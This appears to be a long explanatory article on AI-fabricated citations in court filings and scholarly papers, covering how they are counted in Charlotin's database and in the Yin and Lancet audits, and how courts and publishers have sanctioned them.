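Lawyers signed court papers and scholars cited articles without reading them long before chatbots existed. On one view, AI has merely made this habit more visible, because it is easier to show that a case does not exist than to show that someone cited a real case without reading it.

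The best-known evidence about scholars comes from *Read before you cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003), which examined about 4,300 citations to a famous physics paper and found misprints in 196 of them. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Authors are unlikely to make the same typing error independently, so most of those who made these errors had probably copied the reference from someone else's list.

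If authors who consult the original make new errors and those who copy a reference repeat old ones, the share who consulted the original is roughly the number of distinct misprints divided by the total, or 45 ÷ 196 = 23%. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that only about a fifth of the people who cite a paper have read it. But the method measures copying more directly than reading, because an author may read a paper carefully and still copy its reference from another list to save time.

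The legal evidence includes fewer numbers. The Kansas judge relied on a 1989 Supreme Court decision for the rule that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check, so courts were dealing with lawyers who relied on other people's work well before AI.

Carelessness explains much of why nobody checked, but not why there were so many invented sources to find. A scholar who copies a reference from another paper usually ends up citing a real work with the wrong page number, because someone before them had the original. When a chatbot invents a reference, nobody has read the source, because it doesn't exist. Copying references without checking them used to spread corrupted citations, and it can now also spread fabricated ones, which look more polished than a hurried person's notes.

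Automation bias in the strict sense may describe the Washington lawyer who trusted Lexis's assistant, but it cannot describe Cooper, Kula or Joe, who thought they were relying on a human colleague. Researchers could test its effect directly by giving lawyers identical drafts containing false citations, telling half that a junior colleague wrote the draft and half that AI did, and counting how many citations each group looked up. If both groups checked equally few, deference to machines would add little to the ordinary habit of trusting a finished draft.

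## How many fabricated citations reach court files and the scholarly record

Nobody has counted the fabricated citations in court files. The number people usually quote is a count of judges' decisions about them, from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at HEC Paris. Two teams have each checked about 100 million scholarly references by computer, but their estimates of fabrication in the same medical archive differ by a factor of about 20.

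### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin began collecting decisions in April 2025, after noticing how little data there was on hallucinations in legal work. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

According to the database's own page, Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. He makes an exception for some decisions in which the use of AI remained an unconfirmed allegation, and calls this a judgment call. He does not try to cover all false citations, which would include those that no judge noticed.

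Each entry is one case, regardless of how many citations were false, so a brief with one invented decision adds as much to the total as a brief with 30. Some entries involve no fabricated citation. Of 50 consecutive entries dated 4 to 17 November 2025, 38 record at least one invented case or legal rule, and one records an invented exhibit. The other 11 list only other faults, such as false quotations, misrepresented sources and repealed law. If those two weeks were typical, roughly 1,800 of the 2,334 cases would involve a fabricated citation.

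Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and found that 1,492 of its 2,184 entries (68%) were American. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there, so the share is weak evidence of where the problem is worst. A separate British list had reached 100 cases by late October, according to Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

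### Lawyers, self-represented litigants and growth

Self-represented litigants account for 885 of the American entries in Vaquill's count (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). About 20 more involve experts, judges, prosecutors and others. The proportions have been steady, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives roughly 60% and 40% for the 1,058 American cases listed at the start of June. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 of over 2,000 decisions worldwide involve licensed lawyers.

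These shares do not show which group is more careless with AI, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with it. Judges may also be more likely to discuss an invented case when a lawyer cites it, because the lawyer has broken a professional duty, and might pass over the same mistake by a self-represented litigant.

Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society classified 114 cases from the database and found that they overwhelmingly involved lawyers working alone or in small firms. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 64 of the cases and the defendant in 35. Vaquill found a named AI tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and between 30 and 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

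American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in just over nine months of 2026. The worldwide quarterly count, however, has begun to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far.

Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. This is plausible, since some of the newest models rarely invent references in tests, but part of the fall may be due to the time it takes to find decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Yet the database had only about 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin apparently found about 230 decisions from 2025 or earlier after that report, and the counts for recent quarters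 will probably grow in the same way. If he finds another 59 decisions from the third quarter, its count will match the second quarter's current one.

### Why the count is not a rate

Opinions differ on the size of the problem. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow, told Bloomberg Government at the end of 2025 that it was "metastasizing in size". Charlotin told Robert a year later, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". The database can't be used to settle the disagreement, because calculating a rate requires knowing both how many false citations people file and how many filings they prepare with AI, and neither number is known.

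The number of decisions in the database depends on how often judges notice a false citation and choose to write about it. Suppose that 4,000 filings in a quarter contain false citations. If judges discuss one in ten of those filings, the database gains 400 entries. If they become more alert and discuss one in five, it gains 800, even though the number of filings with false citations is the same. A fall in entries could also mean that judges had grown used to false citations and stopped writing about them.

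Estimates of how many filings involve AI are just as unreliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* covers complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, from four state courts. It reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. But one detection program flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their estimate using filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI writing and filings from before ChatGPT as examples of human writing.

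If the use of AI in court is growing that quickly, a steady number of decisions would mean fewer detected errors per AI-assisted filing. The comparison is rough, though, because complaints mainly allege facts, and most case citations appear in motions and briefs.

### Counting the references that match nothing

Scholarly references are easier to count, because computers can search large indexes that list most published work. Yin and five co-authors, whose estimate for 2025 appeared earlier, used such indexes to check 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives.

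| Archive | What it holds | Papers checked | References checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 261,928 | 21.2 million |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 421,698 | 26.8 million |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed biomedical articles (a 10% random sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million |

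The papers date from 2020 onwards, so they include almost three years of writing from before ChatGPT. The team looked only for titles that do not exist, so it would miss a citation that gives a real title but invents co-authors.

A program first searched for each title in an index the team had built from two open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and accepted close matches in wording. It matched 95.1% of the references, leaving about 5.5 million unmatched. Many of those were not academic works, or the program had extracted their titles badly. The team used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove references that were unlikely to be academic, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. The model then extracted the remaining titles again, and a new search reduced the share to 1.54%, or roughly 1.7 million references.

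Finally, the team searched Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a clear match, or if several papers consistently cited a work with the same title. The second rule allows for real works missing from the indexes, but it would also accept an invented reference that several authors had copied.

#### Subtracting the ordinary errors

Some references fail all these steps for reasons other than fabrication, such as a garbled title or an obscure publisher. Yin's team therefore assumes that such failures have continued at the rate seen before language models came into wide use, and attributes only the excess to hallucination.

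To illustrate the subtraction with invented numbers, suppose an archive receives 1,000,000 references a month. Before 2023, about 1.0% of them, or 10,000, matched nothing. In August 2025, 1.4%, or 14,000, matched nothing. The excess is 14,000 − 10,000 = 4,000 references, or 0.4% of the total. The method doesn't show which 4,000 of the 14,000 make up the excess. The real calculation uses a regression to estimate the excess for each month.

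The result assumes that the baseline stayed constant. If authors had also begun to cite more real works that the indexes miss, subtracting the baseline would count those citations as hallucinations. But changes in citing habits are unlikely to be the main cause, because the unmatched rate was fairly stable in all four archives until late 2022 and then rose in all of them.

The table gives the estimated excess for August 2025. The last two columns show the growth over the period in the share of papers with a few unmatched references and the share with many.

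| Archive | Excess, as a share of references | Excess references that month | Papers with up to 10% unmatched | Papers with at least half unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | +3.6 points | +0.10 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | +1.5 points | +0.17 points |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | +7.4 points | +2.02 points |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | +1.4 points | +0.02 points |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, but nearly two thirds of the 12,738 excess references are in PubMed Central, whose articles have been peer reviewed. The total of 146,932 is the sum of the months of 2025 and is partly a projection, since it assumes that the trends continued to the end of the year. The team considers it a lower bound because their matching is lenient about spelling and formatting.

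Most of the growth is in papers with only a few unmatched references, probably because many authors take a mix of real and false references from a model and check only some of them. A small group of authors submitting wholly invented bibliographies cannot explain this pattern. SSRN is a partial exception, since papers with at least half their references unmatched also became noticeably more common there.

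The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Yin's team suggests that AI research assistants that search the web and automatically write citations became common around then. Hallucination rates are highest in the social sciences and computer science, where other studies report heavy use of AI in writing. Across arXiv's subfields, the hallucination rate also rises with estimated AI use in abstracts. The correlation is moderate (0.44), and AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields.

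#### Who cites them, and who gets the credit

To compare authors without knowing which references are false, the team gave each reference two probabilities. One, p, is the chance that a model invented it, and the other, q, is the chance that it is an ordinary matching failure. For a matched reference both are 0. For an unmatched one they add up to 1. In the round-number example, an unmatched reference from August 2025 would have p = 4,000 ÷ 14,000 = 0.29 and q = 0.71, while one from 2021 would have p = 0 and q = 1. The team then fitted this equation:

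y = α + γ + δ + βp + θq + ε

Here y is the characteristic of interest, such as the number of papers the last author had published by 2022. α is a constant, γ and δ account for differences between fields and between months, and ε is the unexplained remainder. θ measures what is unusual about papers with ordinary citation errors, so β can separately measure what is unusual about papers with hallucinated citations.

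Papers with hallucinated citations had last authors who had published less than those of comparable papers. The gap was 62.1% on arXiv, 62.6% on bioRxiv, 73.2% on SSRN and 27.4% in PubMed Central. Hallucinated citations were also more common in papers by single authors and small teams than in those by large teams. Inexperienced authors know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice a false title, and a single author has no colleague to catch it.

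By 2025, the authors most likely to cite invented work had caught up in output and were producing papers at a high rate. Their output grew by a factor of 1.33 in PubMed Central and 3.13 on SSRN relative to comparable authors, with the other two archives in between. AI may have helped them write more papers, but the study cannot rule out other reasons.

The authors listed in the invented references were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any existing researcher, so models often make up the names too. When the names did belong to real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the people credited in real references from the same month and field. Men's names were also 6.4 percentage points more common. Llama 2 showed a similar bias when it named Joseph Story too often as the author of court opinions.

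The same papers also cited prominent authors more often in their real references than similar papers did. The team calls this evidence suggestive. If it holds up, the effect on who gets cited is much larger than that of the invented references alone, because each of these papers has far more real references than invented ones.

### Flagging references one at a time

A second audit, which Maxim Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, tried to identify the individual false references. Topaz also led the test of 26 models on biomedical papers. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) describes an automated system that scanned 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection that were published from January 2023 to 18 February 2026.

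CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the system checked the papers' references, of which it could verify 97.1 million out of 126 million. It used the identifier attached to each reference to retrieve a record from PubMed or Crossref (the registry of DOIs), then compared the record with the reference. When the two disagreed, the system applied further filters to remove likely false alarms, then searched for the title in four databases. It recorded an error, meaning a corrupted citation, if it found the work under another identifier, and a fabrication if it found nothing.

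This left 4,046 references in 2,810 papers flagged as fabricated. The system's precision was 91%, so around 360 of them are probably real. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the team had validated its approach on 500 records but had given too few details of its methods.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
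|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (at the end of the year) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The "12-fold" increase in news reports refers to the last column. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026.

Here too, most affected papers had only one or two false references (2,564 papers, or 91%), while 246 had three or more. In one of the worst, a 2025 paper on surgical techniques for diverting urine, 18 of the 30 references the system checked were invented. They fit the paper's narrow topic, carried the names of real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, against 10.6 for other types. The higher rate in reviews is a particular concern because doctors use them to learn about the evidence on a treatment.

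Some fabricated citations may not come from authors who trusted a chatbot. The audit also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or poor-quality manuscripts. The same two people were core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total, on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria.

Topaz's team also dates the rise to 2024, but attributes the timing to publication delays. Journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, so articles written with the first popular chatbots would have reached PubMed Central from about mid-2024. These delays cannot be the whole explanation, because preprints appear soon after submission and Yin's team found the steepest rise at the same time in preprint archives.

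### Why the two audits differ so much

Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their estimates of the share of references that are fabricated differ by a factor of roughly 20. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. The team checked about 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of the references checked were fabricated. Yin's team estimated 0.27% for August 2025.

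The main reason is probably that an invented paper has no DOI or PubMed number of its own, so Topaz's system could catch it only if the reference included a number belonging to another work. A model might have supplied that wrong number, or a publisher's software might have added it by mistake. The system did not check the other 28.9 million references, 23% of the total, where invented papers are most likely to be.

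This could account for the whole gap. In the Lancet data, 10,000 papers contain about 504,000 references. If Yin's 0.27% is right, some 1,360 of them are invented. Topaz's system found 51 among the 388,000 it could verify. The other 1,310 or so would have to be among the 116,000 it could not verify, so about 1.1% of those would be false. That rate seems possible for references with no usable identifier.

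A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) made the same objection about identifiers. The reader also pointed to a 2025 article in a materials-science journal that appeared to contain at least nine invented references, some credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The audit did not cover this article because PubMed does not index the journal.

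The filters also tend to make the Lancet figure lower than Yin's. Topaz's team had to be confident that each reference it counted was fabricated, so it discarded doubtful ones, some of which were probably fabricated too. Yin's team didn't judge individual references, and its excess may include real works that the indexes missed. The Lancet figure is therefore close to a minimum, while Yin's is the better estimate of the total, though what it includes is less certain. Only the Lancet audit produces a list of papers that a publisher could correct.

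Neither audit distinguishes a reference that supports a paper's main conclusion from a minor one in its introduction. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the Lancet analysis "simplistic" for this reason. He thinks the bigger problem is that AI cites real sources inaccurately or selectively, which is much harder to detect.

Smaller audits have focused mostly on computer science. *HalluCitation matters*, by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), reports 300 papers with hallucinated references at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, reported 100 hallucinations in papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Yin's team cautions that AI use is especially high at such venues, so results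 from them may not apply to other fields. *Testing Our Foundations*, a survey of computing-education papers, counts a real title with the wrong authors as hallucinated. A rate from that survey would therefore include references that both large audits exclude.

### How many get past review

Moderators at arXiv use screening software to help them reject unsuitable manuscripts. Yin's team obtained 30,981 of the rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, the hallucination rate in these manuscripts was 2.2%, more than four times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, the team estimates that 78.8% of nonexistent references in submissions passed moderation and appeared on the site.

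Moderation is not designed to audit reference lists, and the moderators may have rejected most of those manuscripts for other faults. Poor papers tend to have poor references, so rejecting them removes some false references as a side effect. The result therefore does not show that moderators catch one false reference in five.

Peer review removes even fewer. The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Reviewers or editors may have caught some of the missing 14.7%, but authors also drop references when they revise or shorten a paper. The two percentages come from different archives, so multiplying them would not give the share of hallucinated references that survive from submission to journal publication.

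A journal's prestige gives limited protection against fabricated references. When the team sorted PubMed Central's journals into ten groups by impact, the top group had clearly lower rates and the bottom group clearly higher ones. In the middle groups, rates ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent pattern. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the false references in his audit were disproportionately in large open-access journals. According to his team's website, one unnamed publisher had more than 14 times the rate of the most selective journals.

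Publishers rarely act on false references once a paper is in print. Retraction Watch reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit by February 2026. Topaz later put the share at 98.4% in an interview with the Indian news site ThePrint (2026), so publishers had acted on about 45 of the 2,810 papers. Some of the papers were only weeks old at the time of the audit, and publishers may not have known about the false references in many of the others.

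False references are also entering the tools that people use to check them. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work that other papers cite, even if it has no copy of the work. Yin's team found a growing number of entries, in all four archives, that lead to no real publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists. An author who searches for an invented title may therefore find it listed.

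## Penalties and rules in courts and in publishing

Judges have mostly punished fabricated citations under rules that predate chatbots. Those rules make the person who signs a document responsible for its contents, even if another person or an AI drafted it. Some courts have since written rules about AI, and publishers have begun to reject papers and ban authors.

### Duties that already applied

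Rule 11 covers anyone who signs a filing in a US federal trial court, including a self-represented litigant. It normally makes a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations, and it limits the penalty to what is enough to deter the signer and others from doing the same thing. An opponent who wants sanctions must usually first give the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing.

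Federal appeals courts have separate rules that require parties to cite authority for their arguments and allow the court to suspend lawyers. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that an invented case is not an authority. The court also held that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing the brief, so it generally doesn't matter whether a person or a machine made the error.

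Lawyers also have duties under state ethics rules, most of which follow a model written by the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national lawyers' organisation. They must be competent, which includes understanding the technology they use. Under the duty of candour, they must not knowingly make a false statement to a court and must correct any they have already made. They must also supervise junior colleagues and staff. In April 2026, a federal judge in California fined Fresno lawyer Lenden Webb, mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed fabricated citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026).

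The ABA applied its model rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) summarises its main points. Lawyers should understand a tool's benefits and risks or consult someone who does, and they must carefully review any output they use in court. Managers must set clear policies. Lawyers also need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from its users and might disclose that information.

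Under ABA Opinion 512, how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. But the Ninth Circuit expects whoever files a brief to read every authority cited in it. A lawyer who spot-checks the output of a trusted product might therefore satisfy the opinion and still face discipline in that court.

In England, the High Court set out its powers in June 2025 in *Ayinde v Haringey*, which decided two cases together. Those powers range from a public rebuke and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. In one case, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent decisions in a housing claim against a London council. The judges found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt but did not start proceedings, partly because she was inexperienced. In the other, 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his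 client's research. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It also said that guidance alone was not enough and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps.

### Six American orders

The table compares six orders. It counts only the faults that the judges listed, and some of the filings contained others.

| Case | Faults | Response when challenged | Penalty |
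|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Six invented cases | Filed invented opinions as proof; admitted the truth ten weeks after the challenge | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm; letters to the client and to six judges falsely named as authors |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) | Eight invented cases | Withdrew the motions and paid the other side's fees | $3,000 for the drafter and $1,000 for each of two others; drafter lost permission to appear in the case |
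| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025–26) | 15 invented cases, false quotations from eight real sources | Deleted the false material without explaining it | $15,500 fine and $94,704.38 in fees; claims dismissed for good |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026) | 16 false quotations, five other misstatements | Blamed public databases | $2,500 |
| *United States v. Farris* (April 2026) | Three false quotations, two misstated rulings | Admitted everything | Removal from the case, no pay for the appeal, referral for possible discipline |
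| *LNU v. Blanche* (June 2026) | Two invented cases, several false quotations and misstated rulings | Called the invented cases typing errors and denied using AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

Most of the roughly $110,000 in *Couvrette*, a family dispute over a winery in Oregon, compensates the other side for its legal costs. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke calculated the fine from amounts the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) had set nine days earlier in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio*: $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. For 15 fabricated citations and 8 false quotations, the fine came to $15,500. In March 2026 Clarke made Stephen Brigandi, the California lawyer who ran the case, responsible for 85% of the fee award and Tim Murphy, his local counsel in Oregon, responsible for 15%.

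Murphy was penalized although he neither wrote nor signed the briefs. According to extracts from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026), Clarke accepted that local counsel need not ordinarily confirm another lawyer's citations. But a court rule required Murphy to take a meaningful part in the case, and despite a warning from the judge, he had reviewed none of Brigandi's work before Brigandi filed it. By contrast, Cooper, the Kansas local counsel in *Lexos*, broke Rule 11 because he had signed the briefs.

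Brigandi had not paid the $15,500 by 12 June 2026, according to Vaquill, and Clarke ordered him to explain why he should not be held in contempt. In July, Brigandi told the court that he had never used AI and asked it to drop the sanctions.

The three appeals-court orders show that judges also punish the misrepresentation of real sources. Every case cited in the briefs in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) was real, as were the authorities that the court in *Fletcher* listed. Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer for a convicted drug trafficker, had built the *Farris* brief on a first draft by CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant. The first clue to this was the electronic file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". The Sixth Circuit warned that a trusted vendor's name does not make a tool reliable.

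Other penalties affect a lawyer's right to practise. In the Mississippi case where lawyers on both sides filed invented citations, the judge removed all four lawyers. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that she also barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years. In April 2026, California lawyer Sepideh Ardestani agreed to a settlement with the State Bar that recommended a 30-day suspension and ten hours of training, according to the Daily Journal's *State Bar charges 3 attorneys over AI-generated fake citations*.

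### Candour after the error comes to light

Judges often say that the lawyer's response once the fabrication was discovered affected the penalty. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the truth soon after Avianca questioned the cases. Instead, LoDuca got extra time by falsely telling the court he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away.

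In *LNU*, an immigration appeal, the lawyers first told the Ninth Circuit that the two invented cases were typographical errors and asked to replace them with real ones. The real cases did not support the main points the brief had cited the invented ones for. At oral argument, William Rounds said three times that no one had used AI, but conceded minutes later that the person who drafted the briefs might have. That person was not yet licensed to practise law, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

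The court wrote that it might have imposed lesser sanctions if the lawyers had disclosed the use of AI when they asked to correct the brief. It said that a lawyer making a correction must tell the court and the opponent immediately, describe the error and explain how it arose. Replacing an invented case with a real one is not enough, because doing so does not withdraw the claim that the first case existed.

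In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Heather Hersh's brief challenged sanctions against a colleague for failing to investigate a claim. Several of the brief's invented quotations stated when a court may impose sanctions. The court had to do considerable work to check her answers about its sources. She first said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and later named six databases. The judges looked through the case summaries in three of them and found none of the false quotations. Two others were AI products, although she had not mentioned AI in her first reply. Elrod (2026) wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

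Lawyers who promptly admit to fabricated citations can avoid a penalty. *Parade of Horribles* (NWSidebar, 2026) contrasts *Couvrette* with *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, from the same federal district, in which a firm cited two fabricated cases but promptly acknowledged them and took steps that satisfied the court. *Attorney's Remedies Are Sufficient To Avoid AI Misuse Sanctions, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the lawyers in what appears to be the same case waived the related fees and promised to help educate others about AI.

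In *Farris*, Howe answered on time, admitted that he had not properly checked the draft, and had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice. The Sixth Circuit thanked him for his honesty but still removed him without pay. It stressed the work he had caused the court and the delay for his client, who could not afford a lawyer and depended on a publicly funded one. New counsel had to write the briefs again.

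An evasive lawyer can also receive a light penalty. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the case of the North Carolina federal prosecutor, the judge found the prosecutor's lack of candour serious enough to justify severe sanctions. He chose a public reprimand instead because the prosecutor, who had since left that job, had already suffered professionally.

The best evidence that candour matters comes from judges' statements about what they would have done if a lawyer had been more or less candid. Penalty amounts alone can't show this, because the orders come from different courts and differ in the number of errors and the harm to clients. The law firm Kegler Brown compared *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week, and concluded that courts agree on the duty to verify but not on how harshly to punish a breach. Published orders probably also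 underrepresent candid lawyers, since a judge who accepts a quick correction may never write about it.

### Clients and self-represented litigants

Some penalties fall on clients. Clarke dismissed the *Couvrette* plaintiffs' claims without ruling on their merits. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes another case, in which a court excluded an expert's report because it contained invented references. The plaintiff then had too little evidence to continue and lost.

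Joanne Couvrette, the lead plaintiff, may have contributed to her own loss. The defendants presented evidence that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs, and neither she nor Brigandi rebutted it. Clarke still could not fine her, because Rule 11 does not allow monetary sanctions against a represented client for unsupported legal arguments. He could have fined her if she had represented herself and signed the briefs.

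Courts have sanctioned self-represented litigants for fabricated citations. In *Ferris v. Amazon*, which Elrod cites, a federal court in Mississippi ordered a litigant to pay Amazon's costs of responding to his fabricated citations. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* cites an unemployment case in which a self-represented party had relied on search engines and AI. The court sanctioned that party because the false authority had harmed the other side and wasted the judges' time.

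Other judges limit the penalty to the document. Mealey's *Judge Rebukes AI Use By Plaintiff In Counterfeiting Suit Against New Balance* (2025) reports that an Arkansas judge struck a response that a self-represented plaintiff had drafted with AI, but refused to dismiss his trademark suit against the shoe company.

There is a good argument for leniency towards self-represented litigants, who may not know that chatbots invent cases, may lack access to Westlaw and have no professional training in checking legal authorities. But their opponents still have to search for the invented cases. Courts also have fewer ways to deter these litigants, who have no licence to lose and may be unable to pay a fine. A clear warning before filing may work better for this group than a penalty afterwards, although there is little evidence for this.

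### Disclosure, certification or no new rule

Courts that want to prevent false citations have three main options. They can require filers to disclose their use of AI, require them to certify that the authorities they cite exist, or rely on existing rules.

| Design | Example | What the filer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Part of the *LNU* order, which binds one firm for two years | Swear whether they used generative AI and name the tool |
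| Certification tied to AI | The Fifth Circuit's abandoned proposal | Certify that they used no generative AI, or that a person checked the AI's text for accuracy |
| Certification for every filing | Florida's 2026 amendment | Verify that the authorities exist and are accurately cited |
| No new rule | The Fifth Circuit's final choice | Comply with existing rules, after a reminder on the court's website |

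The argument for disclosing AI use is that it shows the judge and the opponent which filings need a closer look and makes a later denial riskier. In *LNU*, having to swear a statement might have made the two lawyers find out how their staff had drafted the brief, or they might have relied on their firm's ban and sworn in good faith that nobody had used AI. Disclosure works only if the signer knows whether AI was used, and some lawyers in the earlier examples did not realise that Google's summaries or a Westlaw product used it. Disclosure could also draw suspicion to careful users, and a lawyer who copied a false citation from a colleague would have nothing to disclose.

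Florida's rule avoids those problems because it applies regardless of which tool the filer used. The Florida Supreme Court adopted it in late May 2026, and UNC Law Library attributes the change to the burden that false citations place on court staff. The rule concerns a fact that the filer can check, so a false statement about it is easy to prove. It also gives self-represented litigants a concrete instruction, unlike "reasonable inquiry."

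The quoted wording requires only that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", so a brief could comply and still misstate what every case decided. The Oregon Court of Appeals goes further in its notice, telling anyone who uses AI to verify that each case exists, that each quotation appears in it and that each paraphrase is objectively reasonable.

Lawyers can also sign certificates without reading them. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that the contents of the *Mata* filing were true. One of the *Couvrette* briefs included a false certificate of its word count. The California bar has charged another lawyer, Omid Khalifeh, with falsely certifying that he had verified a nonexistent case, according to the Daily Journal. These examples include only lawyers who were caught, so they don't show how many others checked their filings because they had to sign a certificate.

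The Fifth Circuit proposed requiring a certificate about AI use from lawyers and self-represented litigants, but rejected the idea after receiving 13 public comments. Many commenters argued that existing rules already required accurate filings, and the court agreed. Relying on those rules avoids disputes over what counts as AI and spares lawyers from filling out a different form in every court. The Ninth Circuit's advisory committee took a similar view in December 2025, when it described a signature as a statement that the signer has reviewed the filing and takes responsibility for its accuracy.

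Elrod wrote in *Fletcher* that the problem was "getting worse—not better", which is evidence against the Fifth Circuit's decision not to require the certificate, though nobody knows whether the certificate would have helped. Of these designs, Florida's has the most in its favour because it takes little effort and does not require anyone to identify AI. It would be better if it also covered quotations and holdings.

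### Bans, rejections and retractions in publishing

Scholarly publishers have no equivalent of Rule 11, but they control who can publish. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes stricter responses in 2026 from arXiv and ACL, the language-technology conference. It cites a *Nature* news report that researchers who use hallucinated references will face a ban from arXiv.

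Unlike a rejection, which affects only one paper, a ban punishes a person. How many people it affects depends heavily on how strictly arXiv enforces it. In Yin and colleagues' data, the share of arXiv papers with a few unmatched references had grown by 3.6 percentage points by August 2025. If that growth came from fabricated references, a ban for any single one would lead to penalties over about one paper in 28. Banning people only when most of a paper's references are invented would affect far fewer, but it would miss most papers with fabricated references.

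At ACL 2026, checks of the final versions of accepted papers found references to nonexistent work in more than 100 of them. The organisers published a statement on desk-rejecting papers with hallucinated references. Desk rejection normally happens before reviewers read a paper, but these papers had already passed review, so an author can lose a publication this way even if no reviewer found fault with the research.

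A journal can correct a published paper's reference list or retract the paper. Publishers rarely do either, judging by the papers flagged in the *Lancet* audit. Retraction makes most sense when the invented source supports the method or the main conclusion. A correction may be fairer for one false reference in an introduction, provided the journal also checks the rest of the list.

In principle, journals do not treat a false reference alone as proof of misconduct, because misconduct usually depends on the author's state of mind. The US federal definition that governs health research requires intentional, knowing or reckless conduct and excludes honest error. It defines fabrication as making up data or results, which does not clearly include making up a reference. An author who never opened any of the cited papers might have been reckless, but one who missed a mistake in an otherwise careful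 list probably was not.

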